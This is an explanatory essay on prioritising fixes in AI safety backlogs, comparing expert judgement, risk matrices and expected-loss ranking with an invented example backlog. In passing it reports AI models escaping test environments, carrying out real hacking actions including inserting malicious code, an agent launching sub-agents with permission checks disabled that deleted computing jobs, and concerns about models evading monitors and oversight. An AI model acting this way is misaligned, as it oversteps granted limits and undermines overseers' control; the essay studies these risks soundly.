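# Prioritising fixes for AI safety issues under limited resources: informal judgement and quantitative risk ranking

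## What a safety backlog is and what it means to rank one

A safety backlog is the list of known safety issues and accepted recommendations that an organisation has not yet dealt with. At a company that builds AI systems, an entry might be a chatbot that reveals private data when a user words a request in a certain way, or an outside reviewer's advice to keep better records of what the company's software agents do. Ranking the backlog means deciding which entries staff will work on first and which will wait, because there are rarely enough staff for all of them. This work, called remediation, removes an issue or reduces the harm it could cause.

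Older industries keep risk registers, which are similar to backlogs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk register as a record of the risks a firm has identified, along with the assumptions and methods behind them. A register can include risks that nobody yet knows how to reduce, whereas a backlog lists problems that someone could start fixing immediately if staff were available.

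The entries in a safety backlog are of different kinds, and the terms for them come from several professions. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the broadest term, for any conditions or behaviours that allow an AI system to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An "incident" is a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Safety engineers use "hazard", and security professionals use "vulnerability", for conditions that may lead to an incident. An incident has already happened and can't be fixed, so the backlog should list the flaw behind it, which can produce many incidents.

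### Where the items come from

Developers find many issues themselves through evaluations, which are structured tests of a model. These tests check whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability, whether outsiders could misuse it, and whether it has bad tendencies such as bias. But an evaluation measures what a model can do, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that this is not yet a measure of risk. An issue found this way is usually added to the backlog with no estimate of how often it would hurt anyone.

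Red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to expose its weaknesses, can add many items to a backlog at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents with instructions hidden in material such as emails and documents. They made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers then gave each company the attack data for its own models.

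Other failures appear only once people use a system. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that laboratory testing will always miss some of them, and describes a method for finding them from users' responses to a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built to work unattended for long periods exposed failures that none of the company's existing tests had caught. The AI Incident Database, a voluntary public repository, listed 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3* (2026). These counts are a poor guide to which failures matter most, because voluntary reports tend to follow public attention more than probability or severity.

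Outsiders also report problems, sometimes for a reward. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme for safety problems that do not count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. It runs alongside an older security programme that had by then rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The newer programme accepts an attack that hijacks a user's agent only if it works at least half the time, for example, and excludes tricks that only get a chatbot to use rude language. Such rules are a crude form of ranking because they determine which issues reach the backlog.

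Finally, companies invite outside reviewers to examine their systems. A researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR (2026), Anthropic has since patched some of them.

### Why the list grows faster than the fixes

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most are not known to have caused tangible harm, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* notes that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small failure rate yields a large count. One Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs.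 At that rate, a million runs would give 15,000 incidents. Those tests were adversarial, with no permitted way to complete the task, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday use. Presumably many of the incidents share a cause and there are far fewer separate flaws, but someone has to read enough of the incidents to find out.

The best public figures on finding and fixing flaws come from a neighbouring field, software security. Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software and publishes running totals. By 2 November 2026, it had 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, some without that outside review, and maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight of those reported. Some of the gap exists because patches take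 time and many reports were recent, but much of it comes from a shortage of people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes human capacity to check, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck, and says some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average.

This only partly carries over to an AI company's own backlog. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers dealing with a stranger's report, whereas an AI company fixes its own product with paid staff. Business customers using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their working on their own code. But a flaw in a model's behaviour can seldom be fixed by changing a few lines of code. To restore access to its long-running model, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model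 further, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and gave users more ways to inspect and control the work. All of these steps need engineers, and training and testing also use computing power that the company wants for other things.

Staff also lose time before any repair starts. An AI system's output can vary with phrasing, context and earlier conversation, so its failures can be harder to reproduce than familiar software faults (Help Net Security, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, 2026). Reports often leave out information the receiving team needs. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text, while developers also need the version, the access route and the user's location. Only two of the systems include a question about whether the reporter has already made the flaw public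 or is about to, although the teams that receive reports call this critical for setting priorities.

Some recipients have responded with rules of thumb. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), guidance from a foundation that hosts open-source projects, tells bug finders that a report without a working demonstration will get low priority. It also advises them to have their AI model draft and test a fix. This should ease the bottleneck somewhat, though the guidance also says a human should review everything before it is sent.

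The order in which a team fixes flaws matters when some are more dangerous than others, and in software the differences are very large. Attackers end up exploiting only about 1.4% of the flaws published in the main public catalogue, according to The Next Web. That share is down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, while the number of flaws published grew 45% in six months. A team that picked flaws at random would spend nearly all its time on ones that no attacker is known to use. No comparable figure exists for flaws in AI systems, and the share that matters could be higher, but it would have to be far higher before order stopped mattering.

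### Likelihood, severity and cost

Safety standards define risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) quotes this definition alongside broader ones. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs within a stated period, given the protections already in place. The period matters because a 5% chance each year comes to about a 40% chance over ten years. Severity is the size of the harm if it does occur. Criticality combines likelihood and severity to measure how much an issue matters if left unfixed.

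The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{probability of harm} \times \text{size of harm}$$

An issue with a 10% yearly chance of causing a $3 million loss has an expected loss of $300,000 a year. This is the average over many years or many similar issues. In most years the loss is zero, and in a bad year it is $3 million. No company will last long enough to see the average for very rare harms, which is one reason people disagree about using expected loss for them.

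This isn't yet enough to decide what to fix first, because fixes differ in the resources they need and in how well they work. They take staff time, which teams often count in engineer-weeks (one engineer working for one week). They can also delay other work, and the delay can matter more than the staff time. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted on the blog thezvi, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run while it worked on new safeguards. Improving a model's safety can also make it less accurate, according to research summarised in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Even a fix that works as intended can get in people's way. OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately cautious, then had to keep tuning them to reduce needless interruptions. An accurate estimate of the effort a fix requires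 includes this later work.

### Scores and quantities

Many teams give each issue a number from 1 to 5, or a label from low to critical, and never write down a probability or a dollar figure. These ratings are ordinal scores, which put issues in order but do not show how far apart they are. An issue with a severity score of 4 is worse than one with a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Quantities such as probabilities and sums of money do have meaningful differences and ratios, so a loss of $4 million is twice a loss of $2 million.

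The difference matters when someone does arithmetic on the scores. Suppose a team scores severity so that 3 means a loss of $1 million to $10 million, 4 means $10 million to $100 million, and 5 means more than $100 million. The team can fix either three issues that score 3 or one that scores 5. Adding the scores gives 9 against 5, which favours fixing the three smaller issues. But those three would cause losses of at most $30 million in total, while the single issue would cause a loss of more than $100 million. If the team relabels its top band 20 instead of 5, the issues stay in the same order, so the ordinal scale is unchanged. The sum now favours fixing the single issue, which shows that the result depends on the choice of labels rather than on the data.

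Bands also hide differences within them. Losses of $11 million and $90 million both score 4, while losses of $9 million and $11 million get different scores. The rating also depends on who assigns it. In the open-source project, the outside firms and Anthropic's own staff checked 1,752 flaws that the AI model had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, but by Anthropic's count they agreed that only 1,094 were high or critical.

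A quantity can still be a guess, and writing it as 0.05 can make it look like a measurement. Some harms are also hard to quantify. Ziosi and colleagues say that discrimination, for example, is difficult to express in a clear estimate, and that loss of control over an AI system has no relevant history to estimate from. They also caution that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when managers use them to allocate resources. However, arithmetic on quantities is meaningful, and a colleague who thinks 0.05 should be 0.01 can say so and see what changes.

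### Four ways to rank, and a backlog to try them on

Informal ranking leaves the order to experts' judgement, with no set formula or stated probabilities. Scoring schemes assign ordinal scores or labels and derive a priority from them, often with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood bands against severity bands. Quantitative risk analysis estimates the probability and size of each harm in real units and includes the uncertainty in those estimates. It can then rank fixes by risk reduction per unit of cost, which is the expected loss a fix removes divided by what the fix costs. Severity-first rules put the issues with the worst possible outcomes at the top, however unlikely those outcomes are. They sometimes use a risk threshold, a level at which the company must act whatever else is in the backlog.

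The following backlog and all its numbers are invented. A company runs a chatbot and some AI agents, and its safety team has 10 engineer-weeks available.

| Item | Yearly probability of harm | Loss if the harm occurs | Share of the probability the fix removes | Cost of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chatbot leaks account details | 0.5 | $2 million | 80% | 4 engineer-weeks |
| B. Content filter misses one language | 0.9 | $0.5 million | 90% | 1 engineer-week |
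| C. Agent credentials too broad | 0.05 | $40 million | 60% | 5 engineer-weeks |
| D. Gap in screening dangerous biology requests | 0.001 | $5,000 million | 50% | 8 engineer-weeks |
| E. Incident logs not kept | 0.3 | $1 million | 50% | 1 engineer-week |

Item C means that the company's agents hold passwords and permissions they do not need, so a hijacked agent could do far more damage than one with only the access its job requires. Item D means that some requests for help with dangerous biology get past the checks meant to stop them. Item E means that if something goes wrong, the company cannot reconstruct what happened.

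In the fourth column, fixing A removes 80% of its 0.5 yearly probability, which leaves 0.1. The loss is still $2 million if the leak happens anyway. For simplicity, the example assumes that each harm happens at most once a year, that the items do not affect one another, and that a half-finished fix achieves nothing. The last column covers the whole cost, including testing and delay. Losses are in dollars even where the real harm would be to people's health or lives. Many would dispute that conversion, especially for D. The probabilities are also not equally reliable, since a real company might estimate A from past leaks, but its figure for D would be close to a guess.

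All five fixes together would take 19 engineer-weeks, and the team has 10. Which would you fund?

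## Ranking by informal expert judgement

The quickest way to choose is for a few people who know the product to read the list, argue about it and settle on an order. Someone who helped clean up the last leak of account details might put item A first. A colleague might want item E near the top, because without logs nobody can tell whether the other fixes are working. If they also worry about the agents' passwords, they fund A, C and E, which takes exactly 10 engineer-weeks. The minutes record the order but probably not the reasons for it.

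AI companies seldom publish the order in which they fix safety issues. But they and their outside reviewers do publish expert assessments that grade risks and problems in words, and these give some idea of how informal judgement works and what it leaves out.

### Grading problems by whether they change a conclusion

Anthropic publishes reports on sabotage risk, the risk that one of its models acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. In both of these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but listed its disagreements with the evidence and reasoning, and gave each one a severity label.

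| Label | METR's test | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion | 9 | 9 |
| Significant | Adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but does not affect the key conclusion | 3 | 6 |
| Critical | Likely to affect the key conclusion | 0 | 0 |

These are the counts after Anthropic had responded. An earlier version of the first review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues. During the second review, METR dropped six minor and two significant issues when Anthropic revised its report.

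The labels measure how much a problem matters to an argument, not how dangerous it is or how much work it needs. In the March review, METR labelled as minor the possibility that a signal which makes one copy of a model misbehave might also work on the copies that serve as monitors, which would make a safeguard weaker than it looks. METR labelled as significant the absence of one assumption (that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale) from Anthropic's list of conditions for applying its conclusion to later models. A manager who fixed problems in order of label would therefore add the missing assumption before addressing the possible weakness in the safeguard. Anthropic could presumably add the assumption quickly, if it is true, but another significant issue, the lack of direct tests of how well the model can reason without showing it, would take new experiments to fix.

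METR's recommendations are separate from the issues it raises. The first review has eight recommendations and the second has nine, and METR gives none of the 17 a severity label, a rank or a cost. The effort they would need varies a lot. METR suggests filtering discussions of scheming out of a model's training data, which would affect the whole training process, but also making more predictions about a model's performance in advance. In March it advised Anthropic to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. METR comes closest to discussing cost when it remarks that building tests to establish an upper limit on what current models can do is still tractable.

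It would be unfair to expect a schedule from METR, because its task was to check a conclusion and it doesn't know what else Anthropic's engineers could be doing. But someone at Anthropic then has to schedule 17 unranked suggestions, and the labels are little help with that.

### A formula filled with words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much more structure. One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might use its access to an organisation's systems to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected harm that remains after safeguards have done their work, and splits it into parts. In symbols:

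$$R = R_{\text{covered}} + R_{\text{other}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

The covered part is misalignment that emerges on its own and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's control. The second part also emerges on its own but causes harm through an unlisted pathway. The third is misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model.

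Anthropic then divides the covered part into three kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product:

$$R_{\text{covered}} = \sum_{i} p_i \times h_i \times u_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $i$ occurs, $h_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $u_i$ is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think its models have it. "Pervasive" misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so testing should reveal it. "Context-dependent" misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

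This is the same kind of calculation as expected loss, with an extra factor for safeguards. But where the numbers would go, Anthropic puts words:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No rating | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | "Low" | "Likely" |

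For the other two parts of the sum, Anthropic argues that its list of pathways is sufficient and that the risk from engineered misalignment is "low".

Nobody can multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely", so the overall rating is a judgement guided by the formula. Using the formula still requires Anthropic to state its assumptions, and it shows which ones several terms share. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic concedes that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. Better tests for covert capabilities would therefore make several ratings more reliable at once, which is useful to know when choosing what to fix.

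In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the decomposition as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also rejects the claim that the list of pathways is sufficient. A company that lists eight ways things could go wrong and explains how it has dealt with them has learned little about a ninth it didn't think of.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", a change that did not come from the formula. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on models without their normal safeguards. Ten runs led to action against real targets on the live internet, according to the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 model carried out 17 of the 19 actions, including an attempt to slip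 malicious code into an open-source project. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. In three other incidents, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfigured test environment let Claude models reach the internet and break into real computer systems.

Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts of the institute's tests when it published the report. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but its experts overrode their own model and chose "low" as a precaution because they had become less certain. This seems to me a reasonable way to handle surprising evidence, especially since offensive hacking isn't one of the threats the report formally rates. But an outsider can't tell how many more incidents would raise the rating to "medium".

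thezvi points out that a sum of risks can't be smaller than its largest part, so if engineered misalignment alone is a "low" risk, the total can't be "very low". He would lean towards "medium" himself, but notes that nobody has strictly defined these levels. Anthropic may have meant "low" loosely, as "low or less", but then the label doesn't distinguish a low risk from a very low one.

Anthropic seems to have used the label loosely. In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic, called the risk very low but "not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic called it very low but higher than for previous models, so the same label covered what the company considered two different levels of risk. When it introduced Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains that risk is low", although in the August report "low" is a step up from "very low". A reader who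 followed only the labels would have missed the rise in April and might have misdated the later rise.

These ratings also apply to whole categories of risk, while a team has to fix specific problems. ai.rud.is describes the labels as the least interesting content in the report and the incident write-ups as more useful. In one incident, old instructions led an agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of computing jobs. An engineer can work out what to fix from an account like this, but not from a rating of "Low".

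### Asking a panel about importance and effort

Neither METR's labels nor Anthropic's ratings reflect how much effort a fix would take. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts about both importance and effort. The paper ranks areas of work for the whole field of AI security, such as technical standards and protecting models from theft, so its entries are far larger than the items in a company's backlog.

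The researchers began by interviewing senior people in AI, cybersecurity and government to collect candidate areas. In a workshop, 14 participants then refined and scored the candidates. Seven other experts judged how hard each area would be to put into practice. An area's importance is its average rating. Its cost-effectiveness is a composite that compares importance with the effort required and with how much others are already doing. Effort includes both money and the difficulty of coordinating organisations.

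| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | A hub of trusted security resources |
| 2 | Sharing of information and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Playbooks for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Hardware protection for AI systems while they run | A risk management framework for AI agents |
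| 5 | Research on generating more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its own infrastructure |

Only information sharing and the risk management framework for agents appear in both top tens. The national deterrence strategy ranked first for importance but is absent from the cost-effectiveness list. So considering effort changed most of these experts' top ten. A safety team that asks its experts only how much each issue matters would probably get a different ranking if it also asked how hard each issue is to fix.

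The exercise falls between informal judgement and scoring, since its composite is calculated from ratings. Its results also depend on a small group. Two of the organisations whose staff helped write the paper sell related services. One of them, Irregular, sells red-teaming and helped design the interviews and workshop, and specifications for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose these interests and had independent reviewers look for bias. The same conflict exists inside a company, where the engineer who knows most about an issue may also want the budget for it, but nobody has to disclose that interest in writing.

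### Why teams rely on judgement

Informal judgement is fast enough to use during an incident. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including an unreleased one. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to ai.rud.is. Nobody could have built and checked a risk model in that time.

Informal judgement becomes less quick as the list grows, because someone has to read each item. Anthropic's monitoring system filters records of what its agents do inside the company and passes about 50 a week to researchers. At that pace, reviewing 15,000 incidents would take nearly six years. A team can judge a backlog of 20 items quickly, but it needs a cruder filter first when there are thousands.

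Experts also use knowledge that a fixed form would not cover. During the March review, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. One concerned a scan of training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns, for signs that they reward seeking power. The scan had failed on 4% of environments, which a fixed form might have recorded only as a gap. After hearing how staff had checked the results, METR lowered the issue from significant to minor. METR also took into account that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident. This kind of judgement depends on how much access reviewers have. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively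 lightweight.

Experts can also take account of how fixes affect one another. In the invented backlog, items A, B, C and E together take 11 engineer-weeks, one more than the team has. But suppose an engineer points out that keeping logs (item E) would show which permissions the company's agents really use, so that removing the rest (item C) would take four weeks instead of five. If the team does E first, all four fixes fit. A formula can include this effect only if somebody enters it. Five items have 10 possible pairs, and 100 items have 4,950. A team is unlikely to fill in a table of that size, but an experienced engineer may notice the few pairs that matter.

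### When simple rules beat complex models

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer offers a more general defence. He argues that when data are scarce, a simple rule can predict better than a complex model, even though it ignores information. The reason lies in how prediction errors arise:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is error from a method's wrong assumptions, and more data doesn't remove it. Variance is error from fitting the accidents of a particular sample. Noise is the part that no method can predict. A complex model usually has less bias than a simple one, but it has more weights to estimate, and those estimates vary widely when there is little data. A simple rule therefore predicts better when the reduction in variance is larger than the increase in bias.

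In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared simple rules with multiple regression, a standard statistical technique, on 20 real data sets. The task was to say which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression weighs all the clues together. One of the simple rules, take-the-best, goes through the clues from most to least reliable and uses only the first one that separates the two. On the data used to set up the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

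Gigerenzer often cites an example from finance. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 models for allocating money among investments with the rule of dividing it equally. None of the models was consistently better than equal division. They estimated that, for a portfolio of 25 assets, the standard optimising model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat it.

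AI safety teams have far less data than that, so the argument counts against fitting an elaborate model to a handful of incidents. It gives less support to informal judgement. Take-the-best is a written rule that gives everyone the same answer, while two experts who rank intuitively may disagree and be unable to explain why. The rule also depends on past outcomes to establish which clue is most reliable. A team can learn from its own records what predicts a leak of account details, but it has no records of AI-assisted biological attacks to show which clues to use for item D. Gigerenzer's results mostly support using few inputs and stating them.

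### What "low" means to different readers

The main objection to ranking in words is that people understand the words differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates for most of the 1950s and 1960s, gave the classic example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 the agency's analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds they meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

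Defining probability terms numerically does not reliably prevent misinterpretation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The answers were systematically closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even among readers who had the table of definitions. They also varied with the readers' political ideology and views on climate change. Budescu and colleagues later found the same bias towards 50% in samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

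Official scales disagree as well. In the standard US intelligence agencies use, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Such scales also fail to distinguish between very small probabilities, which is where safety teams most need them. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. Item D, with a probability of 0.1% a year, has an expected loss of $5 million a year. If the probability were 100 times smaller, the expected loss would be $50,000 a year, but the same term would apply.

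Multiplying vague terms makes the problem worse. Anthropic rates unknown pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take the first term to mean a 1% chance and the second to mean that safeguards prevent 70% of the harm. Multiplying that chance by the remaining 30% gives 0.003. Another reader might choose 10% and 50%, which gives 0.05, about 17 times as much. Both readings are reasonable, and neither result accounts for how bad the harm would be.

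Agreement on a word such as "low" can also hide a disagreement about what to do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation. The disagreement was visible because the threshold was numerical.

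Social pressure can also change a verbal judgement in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. None of them thought it could do so within three months, but METR points out that five had first answered differently. Three had thought it likely, and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR could not tell whether they had misread the question or felt pressure to agree.

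### How defenders of judgement reply

Kent proposed keeping the words but giving each a numerical range, so that "probable", for instance, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Budescu and colleagues found that printing the range beside the word in every sentence works better than putting it in a separate table. Adding the ranges takes minutes and does not change the experts' judgement.

Ambiguous wording matters less when a team only needs to put items in order. Two engineers can agree that broad agent credentials are worse than a leaky chatbot without agreeing on what "likely" means, and if they misunderstand each other they can ask. Kent's story is therefore stronger evidence against published risk ratings than against informal ranking in a meeting about five items. However, Kent's colleagues were in the same room and had approved the same sentence, and apparently none of them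 asked what the others meant by it. An order is also not enough when the worse item takes five weeks to fix and the other takes one, because the team then needs to know how much worse it is.

Numerical estimates can be given as ranges that show how uncertain they are. This addresses the defenders' last objection, that numbers would imply knowledge nobody has. In the August report, Anthropic says that probabilities for its automated research threat are difficult to assess and that its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood. A range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20" would express that uncertainty and still be more informative than "low". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, examined 888,328 forecasts of world events and found that rounding them into the categories of common verbal scales made them less accurate. The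 forecasters had frequent feedback on questions that resolved quickly, so the finding applies better to item A than to item D.

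## Ranking by scores, matrices and decision trees

In a scoring scheme, experts answer the same few questions about every issue, and a fixed rule turns their answers into a priority. The experts still use judgement, but on one narrow question at a time, and anyone can check later why an issue got its priority. Most schemes in use come from engineering and software security.

### The risk matrix

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel studied risk matrices in the oil and gas industry in a 2013 conference paper, summarised in JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*. To build a matrix, a company chooses the number of likelihood and severity bands, usually five of each, and colours the cells of the grid. The company must reduce risks in red cells, should monitor those in yellow cells and reduce them if possible, and accepts those in green cells.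 Staff then list what could go wrong, estimate the probability and consequence of each outcome, place it in a cell and rank the outcomes.

Many companies also number the bands and multiply the two numbers. The company with the invented backlog might use these bands, with a value exactly on a boundary going into the lower band:

| Score | Yearly likelihood | Loss if the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
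| 1 | Up to 1% | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 | 10% to 40% | $10 million to $30 million |
| 4 | 40% to 70% | $30 million to $100 million |
| 5 | Over 70% | Over $100 million |

The five items then score as follows:

| Item | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Engineer-weeks | Score per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chatbot leaks account details | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
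| B. Content filter misses one language | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| C. Agent credentials too broad | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| D. Gap in screening dangerous biology requests | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0.6 |
| E. Incident logs not kept | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |

A team that takes items in order of score starts with A and C, which use nine of its ten engineer-weeks, and spends the last week on B. The score doesn't reflect how long each item takes, so the team might instead rank items by score divided by engineer-weeks, which gives the order B, E, A, C, D. The team then completes B, E and A and has four weeks left, but C needs five.

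D goes unfunded under both methods. It ties with B on score and comes last on score per week, yet its expected loss is $5 million a year, against $0.45 million for B. D scores no higher than B mainly because the top severity band has no upper limit, so a loss of $5,000 million scores the same as one of $101 million. Thomas and colleagues describe a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million, which would put a $20 million loss in the same band as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo oil well blowout. The lowest likelihood band can instead make a score too high, since a version of D with a one-in-a-million chance would still score 5.

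### When a matrix does worse than chance

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that matrices can also reverse the order of two risks. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of its examples, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The ten-pound spill would get a higher severity rating and so a higher priority, even though the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

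Cox's most serious charge is that a matrix can do worse than a coin toss. His argument uses a grid with only four cells. Put likelihood and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and split each at 0.5. An issue that is low on both gets a low rating, an issue that is high on both gets a high rating, and the rest get medium. Now suppose that the more severe an issue is, the less likely it is:

$$\text{likelihood} = 0.75 - \text{severity}$$

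$$\text{risk} = \text{severity} \times (0.75 - \text{severity})$$

Risk is greatest when severity is 0.375 and falls evenly on both sides. Issues rated low have severities between 0.25 and 0.5, and their risks are between 0.125 and 0.141. Issues rated medium have severities below 0.25 or above 0.5, and their risks are all below 0.125. Every medium issue is therefore a smaller risk than every low one, so the matrix always ranks such a pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

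This happens only when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, but they probably are in safety backlogs, because staff tend to fix issues immediately if they are both likely and severe, and tend not to record issues that are neither. In the invented backlog, the correlation between the two rankings is −0.9, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data. They rated 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian figures for how common each was and a matrix adapted from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, but the matrix did not rate any larger risk below a smaller one. They found such reversals only when they added four hypothetical infections, calculated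 from a curve fitted to the data. Poor resolution was a bigger problem in practice, since risks that differed a thousandfold got the same low rating. They conclude that organisations should keep using matrices, but only to inform decisions. Twelve infections are not much evidence, and the severities were judgements, but the result suggests that Cox's worst case is less common than a reader of his proof might fear.

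Cox also worked out the conditions for a matrix to agree with the underlying risks, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. At a minimum, every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. This rules out red cells in the lowest likelihood band. Probabilities in that band can be arbitrarily close to zero, so each of its cells includes risks with almost no expected loss, smaller than some risks in the green cells.

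Item D is in that band. The company can colour D's cell red only by colouring the matrix inconsistently, and many companies would do so to make a possible catastrophe stand out. Thomas and colleagues found that most of the matrices they examined had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

### How arbitrary choices change the ranking

Of the 30 papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, five used low numbers for likely or serious outcomes, and the rest used them for unlikely or mild ones. This seemingly arbitrary choice can change what gets funded.

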